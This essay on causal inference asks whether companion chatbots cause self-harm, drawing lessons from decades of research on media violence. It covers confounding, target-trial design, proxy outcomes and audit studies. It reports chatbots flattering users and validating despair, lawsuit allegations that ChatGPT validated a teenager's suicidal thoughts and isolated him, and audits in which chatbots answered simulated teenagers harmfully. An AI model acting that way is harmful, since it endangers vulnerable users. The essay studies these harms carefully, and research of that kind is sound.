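# Could a Study Show That Companion Chatbots Cause Self-Harm? Lessons from Research on Media Violence

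## The two disputes and the basic ideas of causal evidence

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies design products for this purpose, such as Character.AI, which offers conversation with invented characters, and Replika, which offers a single virtual friend or partner. Many people use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT in the same way. Since 2024, bereaved families, legislators and some researchers have argued that these chatbots drive some users to self-harm, including suicide. Others reply that people already at risk are the ones who turn to chatbots, so some users would harm themselves whatever the chatbots did.

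Psychologists have had much the same argument about violent television and video games for more than sixty years, and they have never settled it.

### Violence on television and in games

American households bought television sets in large numbers in the 1950s, and people almost immediately began to worry about what violent programmes did to children. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on it in 1954. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published the first large official review. The committee saw preliminary and tentative signs that watching violence caused aggressive behaviour, and it thought any such effect was limited to children already inclined to aggression. But the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, told the Senate that year that the evidence justified immediate action.

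Attention shifted to video games in the 1990s, and much more sharply after April 1999, when two students who had played the shooting game *Doom* attacked Columbine High School in Colorado. Two camps of researchers formed, and both are still active. One, associated with the psychologist Craig Anderson, uses the general aggression model, which holds that repeated exposure to violent media brings aggressive thoughts to mind more easily and so makes aggressive behaviour more likely. The other, in which Christopher Ferguson is prominent, considers the model incomplete or wrong and the evidence for it weak. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, list some of the sceptics' reasons: aggressive people gravitate towards violent games, and a violent game in a laboratory experiment may provoke players because it is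 hard and frustrating rather than because it is violent. Their own survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds found no link between playing violent games and aggression as rated by parents and other carers.

Official bodies also disagreed. The American Psychological Association advised limits on children's play of violent games, while reviews for the Australian and Swedish governments, and one by the Association's own media psychology division, found no evidence that warranted action. In 2011 the US Supreme Court judged the evidence of harm too weak to justify laws restricting the sale of these games to minors.

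### Companion chatbots

A 2026 Pew survey, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship. Young people have been the main worry. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). They found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, equivalent to about eight million people nationwide. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) had put the figure at 13.1% in February and March 2025.

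Some of this apparently rapid growth may come from a change in the questions. The later survey asked about feeling stressed as well as sad, angry or nervous, which probably brought in more people. The number who had ever tried it grew, but regular use seems to have stayed flat. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the later one, but these monthly users made up between 8% and 9% of all young people in both surveys. Nearly two thirds of users in the later survey had told nobody, so a study that relied on parents to report their children's use would miss most of it.

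The lawsuits began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company's product had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot character and lacked adequate safeguards when he spoke of suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and pulled him away from his family. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) reported that by November 2025 Microsoft and Google had also faced suits over teenage suicide or psychological harm.

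People who think chatbots cause self-harm usually point to how the products behave. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering the user, which is dangerous when the user is expressing despair. They are also available all night and will stay on one subject indefinitely. Clinicians describe a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, a pattern at the centre of *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cite a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If such reports are accurate, they establish that some chatbots produce dangerous text, but not how many users acted on it who would not have done so otherwise.

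The opposing position starts from the fact that suicidal thoughts and chatbot use are both common among young people. According to federal figures that McBain and colleagues quote, 20.4% of US high school students had considered attempting suicide in 2023, and 19.2% of young people have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If the two were unrelated, about one young person in 25 would still belong to both groups, which is well over a million people in a population of 43 million. Some tragedies among chatbot users are therefore certain to occur even if chatbots are harmless. The actual overlap is very likely larger, since distress is an obvious reason to ask for advice. Some who hold this view also think the public reaction follows a familiar pattern. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls the rush to legislate a reflex that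 every new technology sets off, and warns against "moral panic".

These positions are compatible, though people often treat them as rivals in public debate. Vulnerable people may seek out chatbots and then fare worse because of them. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and mental health, argues that an agreeable chatbot may most affect people whose illness already weakens their sense of reality or who have few others to talk to. The Surgeon General's committee suspected something similar about aggressive children and television in 1972.

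Chatbots might also prevent self-harm. Four in ten US teenagers with a major depressive episode receive no mental health care, so for many of them the alternative to a chatbot is nothing. In a 2024 survey of about a thousand students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports from a small group, and the survey had no comparison group. But like a bereaved parent who argues in court that a chatbot caused a child's death, these students are making a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot.

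### Cause as a comparison

Most researchers who study causes in medicine and social science define them by that comparison. Take a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night for three months and then harms herself. The chatbot was a cause if, with everything else the same, she would not have harmed herself in those months without it. It need not be the only cause. If a car with worn tyres skids and crashes on a wet road, and either good tyres or a dry road would have prevented the crash, then the tyres and the rain are both causes. In the same way, her depression and the chatbot could both be causes of her self-harm.

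Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chatbot over the same period. Researchers therefore compare a group who used chatbots with a group who did not, and assume that the second group shows what would have happened to the first without chatbots. Nearly everything that can go wrong in a study of chatbot harm is a reason this assumption might be false.

The comparison also depends on what "no chatbot" means. Without the chatbot, the girl might have talked to a friend, searched the internet, or lain awake alone. Using a chatbot could be worse than talking to a friend but better than lying awake alone. The definition also applies to each person separately, so an average can hide opposite effects. If chatbots pushed ten people into self-harm and kept ten others from it, the average effect would be zero, even though the parents and the grateful users would both be right.

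### How a correlation can mislead

Confounding occurs when a third factor raises both the use of a product and the outcome, so that the two go together without one causing the other. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Among 1,000 teenagers, 200 are depressed and 800 are not. Half of the depressed ones use a companion chatbot, against a tenth of the others. Over a year 20% of the depressed teenagers harm themselves, whether or not they use a chatbot, and so do 2.5% of the rest, again regardless of use. The chatbot does nothing in this example. Now compare users with non-users:

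| | Users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed | 100 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 80 | 720 |
| Harm themselves within the year | 22 (12.2%) | 38 (4.6%) |

Users harm themselves at more than two and a half times the rate of non-users. The gap disappears when researchers compare depressed users with depressed non-users. Researchers call this "controlling for" depression. The method works only for factors that they thought to measure and measured well. If a questionnaire identifies only half of the depressed teenagers, much of the false gap remains.

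In reverse causation, the supposed effect comes first. A boy's mood collapses in March, he starts talking to a chatbot in April because he cannot sleep, and in May he fills in a survey. The survey records heavy chatbot use alongside low mood, and a careless reader concludes that the chatbot lowered his mood. Research on violent games has the same problem if aggressive teenagers choose those games. Reverse causation is easy to confuse with confounding because the same fact can produce either, depending on the outcome being studied. If depressed teenagers use chatbots more, that is reverse causation in a study of depression but confounding in a study of self-harm, where depression contributes to both chatbot use and self-harm.

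Selection means that the people who take up a product, or who stay in a study, differ from the rest before any effect can occur. In the McBain survey from November 2025, for example, 27.7% of respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among everyone else, the figure works out at about 17%. Roughly 30% of the chatbot users had recently seen a physician about their mental health, against 19% of the non-users. The users were therefore probably a more troubled group to begin with, but the survey did not establish whether the physician visit or the chatbot use came first, and a few people may have gone to a physician after a chatbot suggested it.

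Who drops out of a study can bias its results as much as who enters it. Suppose researchers recruit 500 Replika users and question them again a year later. Users who felt worse and deleted the app are the least likely to answer, and those who died cannot, so the remaining answers will make the app look better than it is. The app can also look worse than it is if users it helped lose interest in both the app and the study. Anyone judging such research needs to know who dropped out, but that information is often unavailable.

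### Effect sizes

Two numbers appear often in both disputes. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and either end means a perfect one. Przybylski and Weinstein start from an r of 0.21 between playing violent games and self-reported aggression, based on 37 earlier studies with 29,113 participants, and class it as small to medium. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, here about 4%.

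The other number, d, compares two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around an average. If a class that played a violent game averages 53 on an aggression questionnaire, a class that did not averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.3. Each measure can be converted into the other. With groups of equal size, an r of 0.21 corresponds to a d of about 0.43, which means that about two thirds of the players would score above the average non-player. That sounds more serious than the 4%, though both describe the same data, and some of the dispute over media violence has been about which description to believe.

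Neither number can establish cause, since confounding alone could produce an r of 0.21. Both can also be misleadingly small when the outcome is rare, as suicide is. If half the population used chatbots, and using them doubled the yearly risk of some grave event from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the correlation between use and the event would be about 0.004. Most psychologists would dismiss that figure as noise, but among ten million users it would mean a thousand more people harmed every year.

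### The official judgement so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is the broadest expert assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue", but added that systematic studies were lacking. The existing studies were small, recent and mostly short. The same passage includes evidence that each side of the dispute could use: signs that chatbots may amplify delusional thinking in vulnerable people, findings that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use, and small-to-moderate improvements in depression from specialist chatbots.

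A lack of clear evidence for an effect is different from evidence that the effect is absent. If nobody has run a study able to detect a harm, the conclusion will be "no clear evidence" whether or not the harm exists. Almost nobody has run such a study on chatbots and self-harm.

Some organisations have used stronger language. Three months before that review, the American Psychological Association (2025) warned in guidance for the public that using chatbots for mental health purposes can "even harm mental health", but it did not estimate how often this happens. In October 2026 Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, told a research conference that "we are in a public health emergency", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Hashad was expressing alarm, and also said that even the companies do not understand the damage their products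 can do.

No official health body appears to have declared since February that chatbots cause self-harm, and reviewers have mostly repeated the earlier conclusion. In August the Congressional Research Service wrote that long-term effects on mental health were not yet well understood. The same month, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and described the individual case reports and untested legal allegations as "neither population-representative nor causal". In September, Nagata and colleagues reviewed the research on adolescents and found that it "does not point to direct causation" for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but urged closer monitoring of young people at risk. They noted that most of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they questioned people only once. Such studies can seldom show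 which of two linked things caused the other.

The latest official statement is the *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. It lists "the potential for harm" among the challenges and notes that developers added safeguards after chatbots "were linked to individuals harming themselves". "Linked to" accurately describes the present evidence, but would be equally accurate whether chatbots had caused all of those injuries or none of them.

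## Stating exactly what is claimed and what else would explain it

"Do chatbots cause self-harm?" is too vague to test. Using a chatbot could mean spending four hours a night in a romance with an invented character, or asking ChatGPT once how to get over a break-up. Self-harm ranges from an injury that needs no treatment to death. The question also leaves out what users would have done instead of talking to the chatbot.

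*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this problem with a man called Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he does not die of a heart attack before 50. We can't say what effect the weight gain has on Zeus without specifying how he gains it. Likewise, researchers can't say what effect "using a chatbot" has without specifying the kind of use.

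### A target trial for teenagers

Hernán and Robins recommend writing down the randomized trial that would answer the question, even if nobody could run it, and then analysing other data so as to imitate that trial. They call it the target trial. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, set out seven parts of a protocol, with hormone therapy and breast cancer as their example. An invented protocol for companion chatbots could look like this:

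| Part of the protocol | Companion chatbots and teenagers |
| --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, with a phone, and no use of a chatbot for company or emotional support in the past six months. Homework use does not count. Researchers record past depression and self-harm but exclude nobody for them. |
| Strategies compared | (1) Start using one named companion chatbot within a month, with memory and role-play switched on, and use it at least three days a week unless a clinician advises stopping. (2) Use no chatbot for company or support, and otherwise live as before. |
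| Assignment | At random, one teenager at a time. Participants know which group they are in. |
| Follow-up | From the day of assignment until self-harm, death, loss of contact or 12 months, whichever comes first. |
| Outcome | A first episode of self-harm after assignment, fatal or not, found in hospital records, death records or a confidential monthly questionnaire. |
| Effects of interest | The difference in 12-month risk between the groups as assigned, and the difference if everyone had kept to their strategy. |
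| Analysis | Compare the two risks, correcting for dropouts and for people who abandon their strategy. Estimate the effect separately for teenagers with earlier depression or self-harm. |

An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve this trial, because it would push children towards a product that may harm them. But researchers with usage and health records could follow teenagers who started using a companion chatbot and similar teenagers who did not. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues advise against calling such a study an "emulated trial", because readers may think the participants were randomized. Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* that the method fixes flaws in a study's design but does not fill gaps in its data, such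 as missing records of earlier depression.

Each row of the protocol matters, including eligibility. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, recruited two groups of adults to try a mental health chatbot. The second group admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. On an initial questionnaire, 13% of the first group and 20.5% of the second reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Anyone who compared the second group with the general public would find an alarming difference that the chatbot did not cause.

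Choosing when follow-up starts causes more trouble. Hormone therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women began it, so the women still taking it years later were disproportionately those it had not harmed. Hernán and Robins think this may be one reason studies that compared existing users with women who had never taken it missed the early danger. A survey that compares teenagers who have used Replika for a year with those who never have could miss an early danger in the same way. Counting people as users only if they kept going for six months also makes the product look safer than it is, because it leaves out anyone who died before then.

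It can be hard to tell when someone starts using a chatbot for support. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes what the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls "relational drift", in which people take up a chatbot for practical tasks and gradually begin confiding in it. In interviews with nine people who had gone through delusional spirals with chatbots, more than half had started with work or other practical tasks. Hernán and Robins handle cases where people could start at many different times by imagining a new trial beginning every month. Each month, researchers would take the teenagers who had not yet used a chatbot for support and compare those who began that month with those who did not. They would need conversation records to identify when this use began, because the date someone opened an account would be misleading.

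### Compared with what?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of self-harm in a group of lonely teenagers depended on how they spent their evenings. The risk would be 4% if they talked to a friend, 5% with a chatbot that had strong safeguards, 6% with an ordinary chatbot, 6% with a search engine and 7% if they did none of these. The ordinary chatbot would then cause self-harm compared with a friend or the safer chatbot, make no difference compared with a search engine, and prevent self-harm compared with doing none of these. Four competent research teams could each make a different one of these comparisons and publish results that appear to contradict one another.

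The right comparison depends on who is asking. A parent deciding whether to allow an app needs to know what the child would do without it. A legislator considering mandatory safeguards needs a comparison between two versions of the same chatbot, which doesn't show whether chatbots are good for teenagers overall. Many people have a friend in mind as the standard, but not every teenager has a friend who is available late at night. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot is probably the hardest to study, although it sounds simplest. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding may be especially serious when researchers compare a treatment with no treatment, and Cashin and colleagues ask researchers to specify what "usual care" or not starting a treatment would consist of.

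What the existing trials can show depends on what they compared the chatbot with. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health among the 183 participants. This shows only that the chatbot did about as well as word games. A later trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points with the therapy chatbot and 2.5 with ChatGPT, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps both helped, or perhaps neither did, since people who join such trials when they feel low often improve anyway.

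### Hours, features and replies

People who blame a chatbot for self-harm may be blaming the time spent using it, a feature such as memory, flattery or romantic role-play, or a single reply. Each claim needs a different experiment. To test the effect of time, researchers would keep the product the same and limit some people's use. To test memory, they would switch it off for half the users. To test a reply, they would take conversations that had reached the same point and vary only the next message.

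In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) work through these distinctions for experiments on political persuasion. They warn that people assigned to the same chatbot can have very different conversations, partly because of who they are. In their hypothetical example, researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot, and the therapist calms the exchange down while the troll escalates it.

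If a companion chatbot company gave a random half of its users a more flattering version, comparing the two halves would fairly measure that version's effect. But suppose the researchers then looked only at the flattered half and found that users whose conversations dwelt on death fared worst. Random assignment would not make this second comparison fair, because the users' own despair had helped turn the conversations to death. Even the first comparison would not isolate the effect of flattery if the plainer chatbot was also colder, or if people talked to it less.

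Research on violent media suffered from this kind of bundling. Researchers often treated "violent games" as one exposure, though the term covers both a cartoon fighting game that two brothers play on the sofa and a realistic war game against strangers online. A shooting game may also be faster, more competitive and, as the sceptics point out, more frustrating than the game an experimenter compares it with. So when an experiment found more aggression after a violent game, one camp could attribute it to the violence and the other to these differences. Pooling dozens of studies gave a more precise average but did not show which feature was responsible, so parents and game makers could not learn from this research what, if anything, needed changing.

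Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that social media researchers made a similar mistake. They examined 25 prominent reviews and concluded that many studies showed "mono-causal technological determinism", meaning that they treated a technology as a single force that explains a change in children's mental health. "Screen time", for instance, combines homework, friendship and entertainment, and people report it inaccurately. Low mood probably also leads young people to spend time online, and events such as pandemics affect both their mood and their use of technology. Mansfield and colleagues fear that AI researchers will repeat the mistake, and they think self-reported hours of AI use may be an even worse measure than screen time.

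Their diagnosis is convincing, but one of their remedies is less so. They suggest starting from questions such as how to help children adapt optimally to innovation, which is no easier to test than whether chatbots cause self-harm. Vague questions can also mislead sceptics. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that critics of the case against social media rely on trials in which individuals quit for a few weeks, while the case itself is about a whole generation joining for years. If joining creates lasting habits, quitting may not undo them, and a girl who quits alone still lives among friends who have not. The chatbot protocol above also assigns teenagers one at a time, so it would miss any harm to a girl whose friends now confide in chatbots instead of in her.

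Some epidemiologists think that the demand for precision has gone too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a 2016 critique, objects that obesity can no longer count as a cause if only well-specified interventions do. The objection has less force for chatbots, because a company can switch off a chatbot's memory in a way that nobody can switch off obesity.

### Average effects and harm to a few

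Even a precise question about the average effect can miss harm, because a chatbot can raise the risk for some people and lower it for others. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers have a history of depression, and that a companion chatbot raises their yearly risk of self-harm from 20% to 25%. It lowers the risk for the other 9,000 from 5% to 4.5% by keeping them company. The first group then has 50 more cases and the second has 45 fewer, so the total rises from 650 to 655. A study of the average would find almost no effect. Hernán and Robins note in their textbook that when an exposure prevents some cases, the net increase understates how many it caused. Here the net increase is five, although the chatbot caused at least 50 teenagers to harm themselves.

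In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) found no average effect in adults but acknowledged that this did not exclude harm to vulnerable people. But the claim that a product harms only vulnerable people can become impossible to disprove if nobody specifies who is vulnerable. Researchers who test 20 subgroups at the usual threshold for statistical significance should expect about one false alarm even if the product has no effect. Anyone who makes this claim should therefore name the vulnerable group before looking at the data.

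### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

A rough calculation shows how many ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the product were harmless. Glasner and colleagues give a worldwide total of more than 720,000 suicides a year, which is close to 9 per 100,000 people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If those users died by suicide at the world rate, and ChatGPT had no effect, the yearly number would be

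1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000,

or about 2,000 a week.

The calculation rests on crude assumptions. It treats weekly users as a fixed group, though some leave and others join during the year. It assumes they have the same mix of ages, sexes and countries as the world population. That is certainly wrong, since young children seldom use ChatGPT, and it matters because suicide rates differ greatly between countries. It also assumes that users are no more troubled than anyone else, which is part of the dispute. The real figure could easily be half or twice the estimate.

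This figure assumes that ChatGPT has no effect, so it isn't evidence that the product is harmful or safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, an extra 5,400 people would die each year, and nobody could tell them apart from the other 108,000 by counting deaths. The 5,400 people saved by a 5% reduction in risk would be just as hard to identify. The calculation also has no bearing on what a chatbot wrote to one particular person, which is a matter for the courts.

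### Rival explanations

Several of the following explanations could be true at once. A study helps to separate them only if they predict different results for it.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbots cause self-harm | Self-harm becomes more common after teenagers start using them than among similar teenagers who do not start. |
| Distress leads to chatbot use (reverse causation) | Mood worsens before use begins or increases. Delaying access does not reduce later self-harm. |
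| Something else raises both (confounding) | Future users are already worse off before they start. The gap between users and non-users shrinks as researchers measure depression and family trouble better. |
| Unusual people enter or stay in the study (selection) | The result changes when researchers recruit differently or trace the people who dropped out. |
| A feature or type of reply does the damage | Risk differs between versions of a chatbot even when people use them for the same number of hours. |
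| Chatbots displace sleep or friends | Other pastimes that take up the same hours do as much harm. What the chatbot writes matters little. |
| Chatbots harm a few and help or do not affect the rest | The average effect is small, but a clear effect appears in a group that researchers named in advance. |
| Coincidence | Users harm themselves no more often than comparable non-users. The number of cases grows only as fast as the number of users. |

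## Choosing an outcome: from noise blasts to self-harm

The trial protocol for teenagers counted episodes of self-harm. Most studies of chatbots measure something easier, such as how lonely users feel or what a chatbot writes when a researcher pretends to be a suicidal teenager. These are proxy outcomes, which stand in for the outcome researchers want to know about. Researchers have good reasons to use them: few people harm themselves during a study of a few weeks, those who do often hide it, and researchers may not provoke self-harm in an experiment.

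Psychologists who study media violence face a similar restriction, since they can't let participants assault one another. They invented substitutes for violence and have argued ever since about whether these are closely related to real violence.

### Aggression without violence

The best-known substitute is an inflatable doll. In the early 1960s Albert Bandura and colleagues at Stanford University let nursery-school children watch an adult punch the doll, hit it with a mallet and shout at it. In a 1963 experiment, some of the children saw the attack on film. The experimenters then slightly annoyed each child by taking away some attractive toys, and left the child in a room with a similar doll. Children who had seen the attack hit the doll more than those who had not, and many copied the adult's exact movements and words.

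This was good evidence that children imitate adults, including adults on film, but weaker evidence about aggression. Manufacturers make these dolls for children to hit, and hitting one hurts nobody. A child who had just watched an adult do it might reasonably have concluded that this was how to play with the doll.

Adults need a more elaborate cover story. In the competitive reaction time task, the most common laboratory measure of adult aggression, a participant plays a violent or non-violent video game and then hears that a second contest is about to start, against a person in another room. A typical round goes like this:

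1. Both players press a button as fast as they can when a signal comes.
2. The winner punishes the loser with a blast of noise through headphones. The winner sets the volume, usually from 1 to 10, and in many versions the length as well.
3. The participant sees which settings the opponent chose, and the next round begins.

The task often has 25 rounds. The opponent is fictitious, and a computer decides who wins and how loud the opponent's blasts are. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts from the participant as more aggressive. Taylor's original 1967 version used electric shocks as the punishment, but noise is easier to use and raises fewer ethical objections.

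The hot sauce task, which dates from 1999, is simpler. The participant pours chilli sauce for a stranger who supposedly dislikes spicy food and must eat all of it. The experimenter then weighs the sauce.

### Thirteen ways to score a noise blast

If participants set both volume and length for 25 rounds, each produces 50 numbers, which researchers have to turn into a measure of aggression. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 ways to do this. Some researchers used only the first round, because later blasts may be retaliation. Others averaged all the rounds, multiplied volume by length, multiplied volume by the square root of length, or counted the blasts set at 8 or above. Some changed their method from one paper to the next, often without explaining why.

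An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that everyone who has played a violent game chooses these volumes over ten rounds:

5, 9, 2, 9, 2, 2, 9, 2, 8, 2

Everyone who has played a puzzle game chooses these:

5, 6, 6, 5, 6, 6, 6, 5, 6, 6

| Scoring rule | Violent game | Puzzle game | Apparent effect of the violent game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First blast | 5 | 5 | None |
| Average volume | 5.0 | 5.7 | Less aggression |
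| Blasts at 8 or above | 4 | 0 | More aggression |

Something very close to this happened in one of the three experiments that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, in which 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Those who played the gory version chose both the loudest and the quietest settings more often, so the average volume hardly differed. A researcher could have used the same data to report that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect. In the largest of the three experiments, with 214 participants, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect.

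If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold would be 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. The scores overlap a good deal, so the true chance is lower, but someone who tries several and reports the best will still find effects that aren't there.

Elson and colleagues thought that most researchers had modified the task in good faith. Defenders of the task regard its flexibility as a strength. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. This argument has some merit, since a researcher interested in revenge should look at later rounds and one interested in unprovoked aggression at the first. But researchers need to choose their measure before seeing the results, as in a registered report, where a journal accepts the plan in advance. Lobbestael, Emmerling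 and colleagues, in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, have since offered free software and a scoring method derived from data. A standard score would stop researchers from picking the result they like, but it wouldn't establish that noise blasts have anything to do with violence.

### Does a noise blast stand for violence?

Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman published the best-known defence of laboratory measures in 1999. They collected 38 pairs of average effects, one from laboratory studies and one from studies in ordinary life, on topics including aggression, leadership and memory. The paired effects correlated at about 0.73, so effects that were large in the laboratory were usually large in ordinary life too. Defenders of the noise task also point out that people who are aggressive in daily life tend to choose louder blasts.

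Critics answer that two different kinds of behaviour can share a cause. James Tedeschi and Brian Quigley, who criticised laboratory measures of aggression in 1996, offered an analogy that Elson and colleagues repeat. Heat makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge strangers more harshly inside it, but drinking isn't a form of harsh judgement. The analogy is a little unfair, because there would be much less reason to trust the task if violent people did not choose louder blasts. Still, even if they do, a game that makes someone choose a louder blast need not make that person more violent.

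Other objections concern what participants think they are doing. They can't talk to the opponent or walk away, they risk no punishment, and many may simply want to win. Critics such as Ritter and Eslea (2005) and Christopher Ferguson have questioned the task on grounds like these. Participants also copy their opponents. In the largest experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the opponent's previous setting explained about a third of the variation in a participant's next one. One questionnaire meant to detect aggressive motives included an item about spoiling the opponent's performance in order to win more, a motive shared by competitors in most sports.

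The 1999 comparison doesn't really answer these objections. Agreement between laboratory and field studies of memory is no evidence about noise blasts, and many of the field studies of aggression used questionnaires or ratings instead of acts of violence. A later and larger comparison by Gregory Mitchell, based on 82 meta-analyses, raised doubts about laboratory research on aggression in particular. Violent games may well make some people choose louder blasts for a few minutes, but researchers went wrong when they treated that as a finding about assault. In one experiment, students set louder blasts after reading a violent passage from the Bible, and the researchers suggested that extremists who read scripture selectively might become more brutal.

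### Loneliness, depression and attachment

Chatbot researchers have mostly used questionnaires, which at least measure outcomes that matter in their own right, such as loneliness. A chatbot that makes people lonelier harms them even if none of them ever self-harms. The problem arises when researchers use a change in loneliness as a proxy for a change in the risk of self-harm.

In the Replika survey, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) gave 1,006 users a standard loneliness questionnaire, and 90% scored as lonely. Thirty users said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. These 30 were no more likely to be lonely than the other users, which suggests that loneliness is a poor guide to suicidal crises. They had been using Replika for at least a month, so it may have already eased their loneliness. Even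 so, a researcher with only the loneliness scores could not have picked them out. Loneliness also has no single agreed measure, and Folk and Dunn used two in their study of chatbot users over time.

Depression scores are closer to self-harm, but they combine many symptoms. The PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire, has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Most cover symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, appetite or concentration, and only the ninth is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Suppose a chatbot helps a man sleep, eat and concentrate better, which takes four points off his total, but his score on the ninth question rises from 0 to 2. His total still falls by two points, so a trial would record him as improved. Some researchers omit the ninth question, often because they have no way to respond if someone reports such thoughts. A trial that uses this shorter version can't detect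 a change in suicidal thoughts.

Attachment to the chatbot is the most doubtful of these proxies, since a user can be attached to a chatbot because it helps. The 30 Replika users who credited it with keeping them alive were also more likely than the rest to see it as human-like. Many people still find it disturbing for a teenager to love a machine, and they may be right to.

Another problem is that scales of dependence on AI can also pick up ordinary work use and existing distress. Nagata and colleagues reprint an 11-item scale of dependence on generative AI as an example of what clinicians might use. Its items cover whether people have trouble completing work without AI, whether it often influences their decisions, and whether they become restless or irritable without it. A programmer who relies on AI at work could score highly without any emotional attachment, while an anxious teenager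 may report restlessness partly because of their anxiety. Another item covers whether using AI has caused the person concern. If a study then finds that dependence predicts distress, the result will partly reflect distress that the dependence scale itself measured.

### Audits and simulated teenagers

In an audit, researchers send messages to a chatbot and judge its replies. Campaigners and journalists often use audits as evidence of harm. For a 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT prepared questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. According to Education Week (2025), more than half of the 1,200 replies were harmful. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, which reviews such tests, reports that 44% of the replies about self-harm were harmful.

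Audits are good at comparing products. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit in which one researcher posed as teenagers in three kinds of crisis with 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged the replies appropriate in 83.3% of conversations with general assistants, but in 22.2% of those with companion chatbots. The companion chatbots referred the user to a specific source of help in 11.1% of conversations.

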